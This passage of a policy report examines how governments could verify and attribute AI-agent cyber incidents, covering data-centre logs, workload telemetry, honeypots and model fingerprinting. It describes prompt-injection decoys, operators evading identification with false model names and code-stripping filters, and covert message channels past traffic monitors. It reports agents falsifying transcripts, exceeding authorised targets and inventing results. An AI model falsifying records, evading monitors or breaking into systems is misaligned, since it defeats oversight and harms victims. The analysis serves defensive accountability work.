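Providers may also stay silent because the Bureau now treats some older rentals to Chinese companies as illegal. The claim covers data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing, and the Bureau invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything. A provider's lawyer would presumably give the same advice about an informal request from a hospital in Ohio.

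The Bureau will weigh each of the five countries' cooperation on export enforcement when it decides on licences. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system. These threats give Beijing another reason to discount anything Malaysia says about a Chinese customer. A&O Shearman reports that the Emirates get easier terms from Washington, with a presumption of approval for their licences.

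So far, the host states have been cautious. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and would not condone companies that used Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, Garekar reports. Malaysia's trade minister said earlier in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Beijing might find records that Malaysia collects for its own purposes more acceptable than files that a provider assembled to satisfy Washington, but data on chip imports and power use would be of little help in establishing what a single agent did on a particular night.

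The rule may not last in its present form. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January, but it hasn't become law. If a court struck down the rule, data centres could stop collecting the ownership information that investigators would want.

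Even if the rule survives, it wouldn't apply to the billing company if the company ran only its agent's program in Johor and sent each request to a model hosted in China. The developer's log of the requests would then be in China, and investigators would need Beijing's approval to see it.

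## What could monitoring at data centres and cloud providers show?

If the Singapore provider in the hospital case were willing to help, and no law or contract prevented it, it could hand over the records it already keeps, mostly bills and lists of connections. Researchers have proposed equipment that would reveal much more, but they designed most of it to check whether a country is secretly training a very large model. An agent that breaks into a hospital's systems uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that such training requires.

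### Customers and bills

Every commercial cloud provider already records when each rented server starts and stops so that it can charge for the time. These records could confirm the rental dates in Beijing's report. They are fairly hard to falsify afterwards because the customer's bank has its own record of the payment.

Bills are weaker evidence of who was using the server. The account may belong to a reseller or a shell company, or an intruder may be using it, as OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's container. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires exporters of advanced chips to China and Macau to list remote users who are based in any of eight jurisdictions, including China and Russia, or whose parent company is based in one. A similar list for Johor would save investigators a request, but it would contain only names.

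A provider could also ask customers what they intend to do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests combining such declarations with technical data, and investigating further when the data are inconclusive. If the billing company had declared "price research", that would be slightly better evidence than the same words in Beijing's report, because the company would have written them before the break-in. But an intelligence service would also have chosen an innocent description.

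### Outgoing connections

A provider's routers can record the same kind of connection summaries that a telecoms company keeps. In the hospital case, these could show that the server in Johor received, say, 40 megabytes from the hospital. A price list would normally be much smaller, so this would support the hospital's account even though encryption hid the contents.

Many networks save money by recording only a sample of packets, the small pieces into which computers divide data. If the provider recorded one packet in 1,000, a password attempt by the agent that took 50 packets would have about a 5% chance of leaving any trace. The 40-megabyte download would take nearly 30,000 packets, so it would almost certainly appear. Sampled records are therefore more useful for confirming a large theft than for showing that an agent left other hospitals alone.

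Connection records can also mislead investigators about the destination. Thousands of websites hosted by the same company may share one IP address. If the agent goes through another machine first, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, the provider's record shows only the connection to that machine. Customers usually choose whether to keep detailed logs, so the operator under suspicion may not have kept any.

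### How a log can reveal later changes

The provider could edit its records before handing them over, perhaps to hide a Chinese customer from American regulators. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such edits, though it doesn't prevent them.

The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share a hash.

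The provider hashes each entry in the log, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until only one number remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. The provider then deposits the final number with the other state or a neutral body.

Here is an invented log of the night in Johor. Real hashes can have 78 digits, but these have two.

| Entry | Event | Hash |
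|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:58: the customer connects to server 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 02:13: server 12 connects to the hospital | 42 |
| 3 | 02:41: server 12 finishes receiving 40 megabytes | 58 |
| 4 | 03:05: the customer disconnects | 91 |

To combine two hashes in this example, multiply the first by 3, add the second and keep the last two digits:

- Entries 1 and 2 give 3 × 17 + 42 = 93.
- Entries 3 and 4 give 3 × 58 + 91 = 265, which leaves 65.
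- Those two results give 3 × 93 + 65 = 344, which leaves 44.

The provider sends the number 44 to Washington and Beijing within the hour, but neither government can tell from the number what happened on the server.

Three months later, American investigators ask whether the server contacted the hospital. The provider gives them entry 2 and the numbers 17 and 65. They hash the entry themselves and get 42. Combining 17 with 42 gives 93, and combining 93 with 65 gives 44, the number they have had since June. They now know that entry 2 was in the log that night, and the provider hasn't had to show them the other three entries.

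Suppose the provider had instead changed entry 2 to name a different destination, and the new entry's hash was 87. Combining 17 with 87 gives 38, and combining 38 with 65 gives 79, so the investigators would know something was wrong. A forger could defeat this toy version by claiming that entry 1's hash was 2, because 3 × 2 + 87 is also 93. Real hash functions are designed so that nobody can find such a substitute in any practical amount of time.

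Even in a log of a million entries, investigators need only about 20 other hashes to check one entry. The provider should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, investigators could work out entry 1 by hashing every likely customer and time until they got its hash, 17. If the provider also sorts the entries by destination, and somebody checks the sorting, it can prove that the log contains no connection to a particular hospital by disclosing the two neighbouring entries that the connection would have appeared between.

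However, that proves only that the connection isn't in the log. If a router never recorded the connection, there was nothing to hash. If the provider recorded a false destination at 02:13, the number 44 would prove only that the false entry hadn't changed since. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, and hashing those transcripts afterwards would only have preserved the falsehoods. The provider could also claim to have lost entry 2, which can't be recovered from the lodged number.

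Requiring the provider to lodge the number every hour would make lying harder, because it would have to falsify an entry before it knew that anybody would ask about it. Victims can take far longer than an hour to learn of an incident; Services Australia didn't hear of its break-in for 83 days. Both governments could also use the lodging time to establish the latest time each entry could have been written, whatever the provider's clock showed. They should compare the numbers they receive, because the provider could keep two logs and give each government the number from a different one.

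The technology is old and works at large scale. Web browsers rely on public logs of this type to catch fraudulent certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. Some cloud companies also hash activity logs so that customers can detect changes. No provider appears to deposit numbers from its connection logs with a foreign government.

### What a server can attest

Some processors can show what software a server was running, which a connection log doesn't. They do this through attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. Anyone who has the manufacturer's matching public key can check the signature, then compare the hash with the hash of a known program or model.

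In the hospital case, an attestation from that night could establish which model was running in Johor, and therefore which government should have sent the warning under Bessent's description of the channel. A later attestation could help confirm that the operator had replaced the agent with a corrected version. Neither would normally reveal the employee's instruction, because the agent received it after the software had started.

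Some leading AI chips already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret while the chip works on it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout. But confidential computing can also make checking harder, because it stops the provider from looking inside the server. Unless someone requires customers to save their attestations, the provider can give less evidence of what happened there than it could before.

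Both governments would also have to trust the chip's maker. Beijing would be relying on a key that an American company had put in the chip, and Washington would have the same problem with a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), includes untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" for this approach.

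### The Oxford plan for checking data centres

Harack and colleagues consider how rival states could check each other's AI data centres without exposing secrets. In their main proposal, a data centre submits hashes of the models, code and data it uses. Its owner later takes the originals to a neutral data centre that both states have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the originals match the hashes, test whether the work followed the agreed rules and release only the result. The hashes could come from confidential-computing chips or from new devices on the data centre's network. Engineers might be able to design and install the network devices within several months, whereas new chip features would take years to spread.

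The report concluded that states could verify rules about AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It was much less hopeful about weapons and other mobile devices that use AI. To make these conclusions more robust, it adopted four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of large models over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
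- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

These assumptions may well make the technical problem look harder than it is. Political cooperation, however, could easily fall short of what the plan requires. Both states would have to let each other inspect the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously, but neither of the September passages provides for even one inspection. The plan also has only two main parties, a state that proves a claim and a state that checks it. In Johor, the provider, the building's owner and Malaysia would also have to agree.

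Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, within political limits. They considered systems for detecting and responding to AI emergencies unverifiable in 2025, and gave them only a "maybe" after five years of serious work. The incident channel resembles both. A warning about a particular break-in is shared knowledge, which the recipient can compare with other evidence. To find out whether any warnings are missing, a state would need something closer to an emergency detection system.

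Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run. They describe six approaches. Three use chips or devices outside the chips, and the other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They expect that states could evade the technical approaches until research advances substantially, while the human ones could provide some assurance with little preparation. For example, an employee who knows about a concealed break-in could report it without any new hardware.

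For now, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit.

### Telling training from other work

Some newer research tries to identify what kind of work a chip is doing without reading the data. Unlike inference, which is the use of a finished model, training also requires the chip to work backwards through the model to correct it. This step takes about twice as many operations as producing the output, and it affects the chip's power use.

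In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings every second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Their program was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training a model, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. When they disguised training in ways the program had not encountered, its average accuracy fell to 92.2%, and the best disguises lowered it considerably further.

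These readings come from software that whoever controls the machine could alter. The cloud provider can do this, though a customer on a shared server usually can't. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid small training updates among ordinary inference. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the short dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98%.

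They tested only one chip, though. An inspector would also have to install the sensor and probably monitor it on site. States may suspect the inspector of spying, since other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct models and users' text.

The bigger problem for agent incidents is that even a perfect classifier of this type would only label the activity "inference". That label would apply to the billing company's agent and to every harmless agent in the same data centre. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether providers could use their data to recognise inference that involves malicious cyber activity. Neither of the two 2026 studies attempts this.

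Further research might make it possible to distinguish agents from chatbots. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) found that coding agents took in about 355 tokens for every token they produced, compared with fewer than ten for chat. But an agent collecting price lists would probably produce much the same chip activity as one stealing patient records.

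Much of an agent's work also happens away from the AI chips. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) studied ten agent applications and found that searches, tools and the closed environments where agents run code often took most of the time and money. The program that sent the password to the hospital could have run on an ordinary processor, where a sensor on the AI chip would miss it.

Even the number of agents at work is hard to infer from electricity use. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a service that runs agents on more than 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, while the chips' power use fell only to 80%.

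Power readings could still help to check one claim in a report, that the agent was shut down at a particular time. If Beijing said that the operator had shut down the agent at 03:05, and the billing company had the whole server to itself, an idle chip from then on would be consistent with that. On a shared server, other customers' work would keep the chip busy even after a shutdown. The chip would also be idle if the operator had moved the agent elsewhere, and the report would then be false.

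### Recording all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious device, which would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The device would sit on every link to the outside world and send only the hashes to the inspecting state, while the data centre kept the original traffic. Inspectors would later choose some of the hashes, and the data centre would have to send the matching originals to a secure facility, where computers would check them without showing them to the inspectors.

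Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the device. The data centre therefore gets a copy of the outgoing signal through an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre that divides light between two cables. The data centre can then confirm that only hashes are leaving, and neither state has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device also rewrites unimportant parts of each packet and changes the timing, because an operator could use either to send hidden messages.

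Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and they check k at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one in every 1,000 records is false, checking 3,200 gives them about a 96% chance.

The device could provide strong evidence about the hospital break-in if the operator cooperated. The agent's connection to the hospital would probably be encrypted, so the device would hash encrypted data, and the billing company might be the only one with the keys. If the company handed over the session and its keys, the hashes would show that it hadn't substituted an innocent session. If it refused, investigators would have only a hash of data they couldn't read. Cankaya and colleagues mainly consider a data centre that provides answers from its own models, and in their design the data centre stores any keys.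 A provider that rents out whole servers would have to require its customers to store them.

Another weakness of the design is that an operator could hide messages in a model's choice of words. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. An agent's commands are much smaller than a model, so an operator could secretly send them to an accomplice's machine in another country and open the connection to the hospital from there.

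Nobody had built the device when the design appeared in 2026. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A full installation would need reliable physical monitoring, because one unnoticed cable or radio link would let traffic bypass the device.

### Finding one agent

Large training runs are much easier to find than agents because they need so much hardware. Baker and colleagues study only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days would use 2.88 million chip-hours. If one server with eight chips can run 50 agents, a single agent working for an eight-hour night uses about 1.3 chip-hours, less than a millionth of that amount.

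This difference undermines a method called compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. A data centre would register what its chips did, and inspectors would check the register, partly by rerunning some of the work. The centre would then show that the chip-hours not accounted for were too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a centre with 758 H100s accounts for 99.9% of a 30-day month. The remaining 546 chip-hours are far too few to train a leading model, but enough for the billing company's agent to work for more than 400 nights.

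A large group of agents can run on few chips. If each server ran 50 agents, the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case would need 24 servers, with 192 chips in total. That is about a quarter of the 758 H100s at which the US remote-access rule begins to apply.

The figure of 50 is an assumption, and published measurements vary with the hardware and the model. *AgentServe* (2026) used six agents as the upper limit for an Nvidia A5000, a much weaker card than the H100, running small models. Eight such cards would run 48 agents, which is close to 50 partly by chance. *AgentPerfBench* tested 66 agent set-ups on more varied systems. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 200 to 320 changed the output by 10% or less in 41 of them and reduced it by more than 10% in 15. A limit of around 200 therefore seems plausible for a powerful server, though it could host more agents if many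 were waiting for a website or a tool.

| Agents per eight-chip server | Servers for 1,200 agents | Chips | Share of 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48 | 384 | 51% |
| 50 | 24 | 192 | 25% |
| 200 | 6 | 48 | 6% |

The group would reach the limit only if each server could run no more than 12 agents. Future groups will probably need fewer chips. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems did much better than the generation that includes the H100 in a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. But newer chips count for more towards the limit, which offsets some of that gain.

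Random checks are also unlikely to find a single harmful run. The two-week sample in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* contains 948,400 sessions from one service. If one of them were the break-in, an inspector who examined 3,200 at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. If someone invented a program to recognise harmful sessions, and its false-alarm rate matched that of Rahman and Tajdari's program for recognising training, it would still flag about 29,000 harmless sessions.

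Harack and colleagues note that inspectors might have to examine a large share of AI use, because even a small amount can be dangerous. They also note that the same output can be legitimate for a security tester and criminal for an intruder. For example, OpenAI's agents had permission to attack the practice targets in their test, but similar commands were a break-in when they reached Hugging Face.

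Investigators who already know about an incident can search for it directly instead of relying on a random sample. If the hospital gives the provider an address and a time, the provider could search its connection records in minutes. The same records could help find unreported break-ins if the provider looked for servers that contacted unusually many addresses, a pattern many security teams already watch for. But an agent collecting price lists from thousands of hospital websites would look much like one searching them for weaknesses.

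## How can an agent's actions be traced to an operator, a developer or a state?

In the hospital case, American investigators might eventually obtain the hospital's log, the provider's customer file and a list of the server's connections. They would still have to establish whether an AI agent or a person broke in, which model the agent used, who ran it, and whether the Chinese government is legally responsible. Each question needs its own evidence. For example, proof that a Chinese model logged in to the hospital's systems would not establish who ran it.

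| Question | Most useful evidence | What can mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | The intruder's speed and adaptability; behaviour on decoy servers | Fast scripts, or people using AI for some steps |
| Which model was it? | The developer's log; writing style and habits | False names, imitations and models nobody has tested |
| Who ran it? | Account and payment records; the operator's own machine | Stolen accounts, resellers and shell companies |
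| Is a state responsible? | Orders, contracts and intelligence about the operator | The operator's nationality or language, or the server's location |

### Detecting an agent

An intruder that adapts to something unexpected within a second or two is probably an AI agent. A script can try passwords faster than any person but usually fails when a website does something the script's author didn't expect, while a person can adapt but needs time to read and type.

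Researchers test whether an attacker is an AI agent with honeypots, decoy servers that have no legitimate users. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes decoys containing hidden instructions for any language model reading them to take an extra step, a technique called prompt injection. A visitor that complied faster than a person could was probably an agent. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential agents. If the test had wrongly flagged one ordinary attack in a million, it would have produced about eight detections with no agents present. Agents probably make up a larger share of attackers today, so a detection now is more believable.

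Newer models often recognise prompt injections that ask them to identify themselves. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 runs in which a published injection asked five models for their names, and none gave its own. In the 21 runs that the researchers could assess fairly, every agent recognised the injection, and 12 called the server a trap. The agents still sent some replies, including empty messages and invented names, so the injection could still reveal that a model was reading the page.

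A hospital can run a decoy, or honeypot, on its own network without help from Singapore or Malaysia, but the decoy only works if it is installed before the break-in and the agent finds it. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which a hacking agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues about them, and 19% when they didn't.

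### Recognising the model

Pasquini and colleagues got better results by requiring identification before giving the agent something it was trying to get. One of their decoys offers fake passwords for an electricity company's equipment. To get them, a visitor must state which model it is using and write a few short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.

Agents often give several model names, many of them belonging to retired models, so the researchers' software accepts the first plausible name that isn't on a list of common false ones. If it finds none, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It counts short sequences of characters, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and picks the model with the most similar pattern.

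The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of hacking task. On the two decoys that collected both names and writing, the method that combined them identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. Using names alone identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs across three decoys. Using writing alone did so in only 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing.

An operator can defeat most of this by telling an agent to give a false name. When the researchers gave six models this instruction, the agents used the specified name in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. Writing style still identified the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction, although this test was evidently easier than the main one. The researchers then made the software ignore any name for which it had no writing samples, which raised the combined method's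 accuracy to 79%. However, all the false names in the test belonged to models outside the set of 15. An operator who chose a name from inside the set would get past this defence, and could blame a Chinese or an American developer.

Most victims won't have a decoy that asks questions, so investigators would have to rely on what the agent did. Pasquini and colleagues cite a method that identified a model's family from its typed commands in 98% of sessions, but the test included only seven candidate models and one hacking scenario.

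Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, identified 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and pauses on Wikipedia and Amazon. Accuracy, measured by an F1 score that falls when the test misses a model or wrongly names it, ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the model and the task. In these tests, all the agents used the same harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. A test trained on one harness and used on another did little better than guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the average score back to between 74% and 81%.

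The harness also leaves traces. One of Pasquini and colleagues' decoys leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the caller gives up. Another check relies on some harnesses hiding part of a password before the model sees it. With four harnesses to choose from, these checks identified the right one in 92% of runs. Knowing the harness would rarely identify the operator, since anyone can download a popular one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds network and browser traces, but an operator can fake some of those too, such as the browser's reported name.

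### How a good test can name the wrong model

Suppose a test flags the model that caused an incident (the source) 95% of the time and wrongly flags any other model 2% of the time. Investigators use it on 50 models, each equally likely to be the source. Over 1,000 incidents, the test would flag the source 950 times. It would also wrongly flag the 49 other models 49 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 980 times. A flagged model would therefore be the source in 950 of 1,930 cases, or about 49%.

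The investigators can do better by considering all 50 results together. If the test flags only one model, that model is 95% likely to be the source, assuming the test's errors are independent. However, the test would flag exactly one model in only about 37% of incidents. In most of the others, it would flag several.

Other evidence can shorten the list of candidates. If the hospital's log left only three plausible models, a flagged one would be about 96% likely to be the source. But the source may not be on the list at all, perhaps because a laboratory hasn't released it. If the source were missing in one incident in five, the 49% would drop to about 44%. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that spotting unknown models was much harder than telling known ones apart. The model that was easiest to identify when it was included among the known models was among the hardest to recognise as new when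 it was left out.

Repeated observations can also help identify an agent's model. *CAPTA* (2026) asks an agent multiple-choice questions and compares its answers with how often each known model picks each option. Suppose model A picks the first option 70% of the time and model B picks it 40% of the time. If an agent picks it seven times out of ten, A is about six times as likely as B to have produced those answers. But this calculation assumes the answers are independent, and an intruder has no reason to answer the questions.

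Even a correct match may identify only a model's family. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that evidence about the family doesn't prove which version of the model it was or which company's service supplied it. It also cites work in which a provider trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Under the channel as Bessent described it, knowing the model's family might be enough to decide which government should have sent a warning, but it wouldn't show which company should search its logs.

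### Finding the operator

A developer's account records and a cloud provider's bills can lead only to a stolen card or a shell company, so the operator's own machine is often better evidence of who ran the agent.

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker who had run the Chinese model DeepSeek through a freely available harness called Hermes Agent. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that the agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed the whole operation publicly. The researchers could see the models, the tools and the operator's instructions, but they identified the operator only as a Chinese speaker with two aliases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* says the hacker used both Chinese and Western models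 against targets in Asia, so a model's nationality would have been a poor guide to the operator's in this case.

Agent identifiers would let investigators trace an agent more directly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent ID as a container of information about a particular agent, and identity binding as a link between an agent and a legal person, such as a company. If the billing company's agent had presented an ID when it logged in, the hospital could have recorded the ID along with the address.

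*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a national identity system for agents in China. Agents would normally stay anonymous, but a harmful action could be reliably traced, subject to due process, to whoever is legally responsible for the agent. That could work well inside China, but in the hospital case American investigators would probably need Chinese officials to look up the name, so the evidence would again depend on the government they were trying to check.

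The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that identity schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Even a good scheme would mainly help trace operators who are willing to be identified, because an intelligence service could run its agent without an ID or with somebody else's.

### Asking developers to search their logs

In the port case, Chinese investigators could send Washington a trace from the port's records and ask American developers to look for it in their logs.

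Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, have designed and tested a search of this kind. Investigators put distinctive content where an agent will read it, note the time, and ask the companies that host models to search their logs for a short period around then. Existing text can also work, provided it is long and unusual enough. The port wouldn't need to plant anything if the agent had copied a shipping record with a unique 20-character number:

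1. The port's log shows that the agent opened the record at 02:14.
2. Beijing sends the number to Washington with a window from 02:04 to 02:24, to allow for inaccurate clocks.
3. Each developer searches the text that its customers' agents sent to its models in those 20 minutes.
4. A developer that finds the number can identify the session and the account, suspend the account and preserve the log.

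Searching for an exact code takes little computing and is accurate if the operator isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code that they put into test conversations and every random code that they planted in servers' replies to a hacking agent. But an agent that summarises each page before passing it to the model may lose the code, and an operator can add a program that removes or rewrites codes. When Chocron and colleagues tested a filter built with knowledge of the codes, the agent's success rate at hacking tasks fell from 46% to 9%, because the filter also damaged information that the agent needed. A better filter might do less damage.

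When operators hide, the researchers plant a combination of ordinary properties, such as a page's purpose, layout and tone, and a program then looks for sessions with enough of them. The results below are for five planted properties. The last column shows the results when the operator knows every property that investigators might plant, but not which five they chose, and rewrites any that it finds.

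| Type of session | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

False matches matter most when many people are using the service. If a developer had 10,000 sessions during the 20 minutes, a 3.6% error rate would wrongly match about 360 innocent sessions. That rate is uncertain because it comes from only 150 unmarked hacking sessions. A stricter rule, with nine planted properties in a conversation, reduced false matches to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked sessions.

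Matching therefore works best when an honest operator's agent has gone wrong, which is also the kind of incident governments are most likely to admit. It can't help in the hospital case, because no developer has a log to search.

### Matching without showing the trace

Beijing might not want to tell the American developer which shipping records the agent had copied, and the developer couldn't give Beijing its whole log. In Chocron and colleagues' design, the developer does the searching, which keeps other customers' sessions hidden from Beijing but lets the developer see the trace.

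A method called private set intersection can also hide the trace. Each side hashes its data, then disguises each hash with its own secret number. The result is the same whichever side applies its secret first.

In an example with very small numbers, each side disguises a hash by raising it to the power of its secret number and keeping the remainder after dividing by 23. Beijing's secret number is 3 and the developer's is 7.

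- Beijing's record number has the hash 5. Since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which leaves 10, Beijing sends 10.
- The developer multiplies seven 10s, which leaves 14, and sends that back.
- The developer's log has two entries in the window, with hashes 5 and 8. Seven 5s leave 17 and seven 8s leave 12, so it also sends 17 and 12.
- Beijing multiplies three 17s, which leaves 14, and three 12s, which leaves 3. The 14 matches, so the record number is in the developer's log.

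With numbers of realistic size, which can have hundreds of digits, the developer couldn't work out the record number and Beijing couldn't work out the other entry. Beijing would learn how many entries there were, unless the developer added dummy entries.

To identify the account, Beijing would have to say which entry matched. The developer should then insist on seeing the record number. Otherwise, Beijing could claim that a random entry matched to learn about a customer. The developer would also need to limit the number of searches, because a government could use them to find out whether anyone had typed a particular dissident's name.

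The method finds only exact matches, so it would work with a record number but not with a page's tone or layout. It also can't show whether the developer included its whole log in the search.

### When the answer is "no match"

A "no match" from every American developer could mean that no American model was involved, or that the operator had downloaded an American model and run it independently. The agent may also have shortened the record number. A developer may have deleted the log, searched the wrong 20 minutes because its clock and the port's were out of sync, or left out the session on purpose.

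Chocron and colleagues assume that the developer processes each request faithfully. That assumption may be reasonable for police in the developer's own country, but a rival government would want some way to check it.

Test searches could check whether a developer's searches miss matches. A body that both governments trust would open ordinary accounts with the developer, send distinctive sentences to the model, and later mix searches for those sentences with genuine requests. If the searches were private, the developer couldn't tell which were tests. A developer whose searches missed 10% of matches at random would have only about a 12% chance of finding all 20 of 20 test sentences.

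Tests would reveal a careless search more easily than a dishonest one. A developer that wanted to protect one customer could leave that customer's sessions out of the search and still find every test sentence. If the developer had already deposited hashes of its complete log, inspectors could compare them with the entries it searched, but they would need permission to do so.

### A developer accuses a state

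Developers can sometimes trace an attack without a request from a victim. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

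Anthropic could see the group's accounts, its instructions to Claude and the pace of the work, which reached several operations a second. This is strong evidence that Claude, acting as an agent, carried out much of the campaign. Over ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The evidence of state involvement is much harder to assess. Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), but it didn't explain in its report what connected the accounts to the Chinese government. Security researchers also criticised the company for leaving out indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file hashes, which other defenders could have used to look for the same group. China rejected the claim, according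 to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence. Publishing how it had identified the group could have helped the group hide next time, and some of the evidence may have come from governments. The attribution may well be right, but no one outside the investigation, including Chinese officials, could check it.

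The US government also has difficulty checking Chinese accusations. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the country's national time centre. The ministry said the agency had stolen information from employees' phones in 2022 through flaws in a foreign brand's messaging service (Fortune, 2025). The phones and the centre's computers are in China, so US officials would have to rely on whatever Chinese investigators chose to release.

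The GTG-1002 case is also a reason to be careful with developers' logs. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. A government that read only Anthropic's log might count break-ins that never happened, and would need the victims' logs to correct the count.

### When a state is responsible

The usual rules on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts and governments often treat the main articles as binding custom, even though they are not a treaty.

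A state is responsible for the actions of its own organs, including its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. The same is true of companies to which it has given public powers. It is responsible for other private conduct mainly if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Iran had taken on responsibility for students' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, because its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it.

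Control is difficult to prove. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but didn't hold it responsible for their abuses because Nicaragua hadn't shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 a UN war crimes tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility in 2007.

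Under any of these tests, the break-in by the billing company is not China's act unless officials were behind it. The company's nationality isn't enough, and state ownership wouldn't be enough by itself either. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help its intelligence services, but that general duty isn't evidence that anyone asked this company to do anything. The server's location is even weaker evidence. According to the UN experts' 2015 report on norms, an operation's origin in a state's territory may be insufficient to attribute it to that state.

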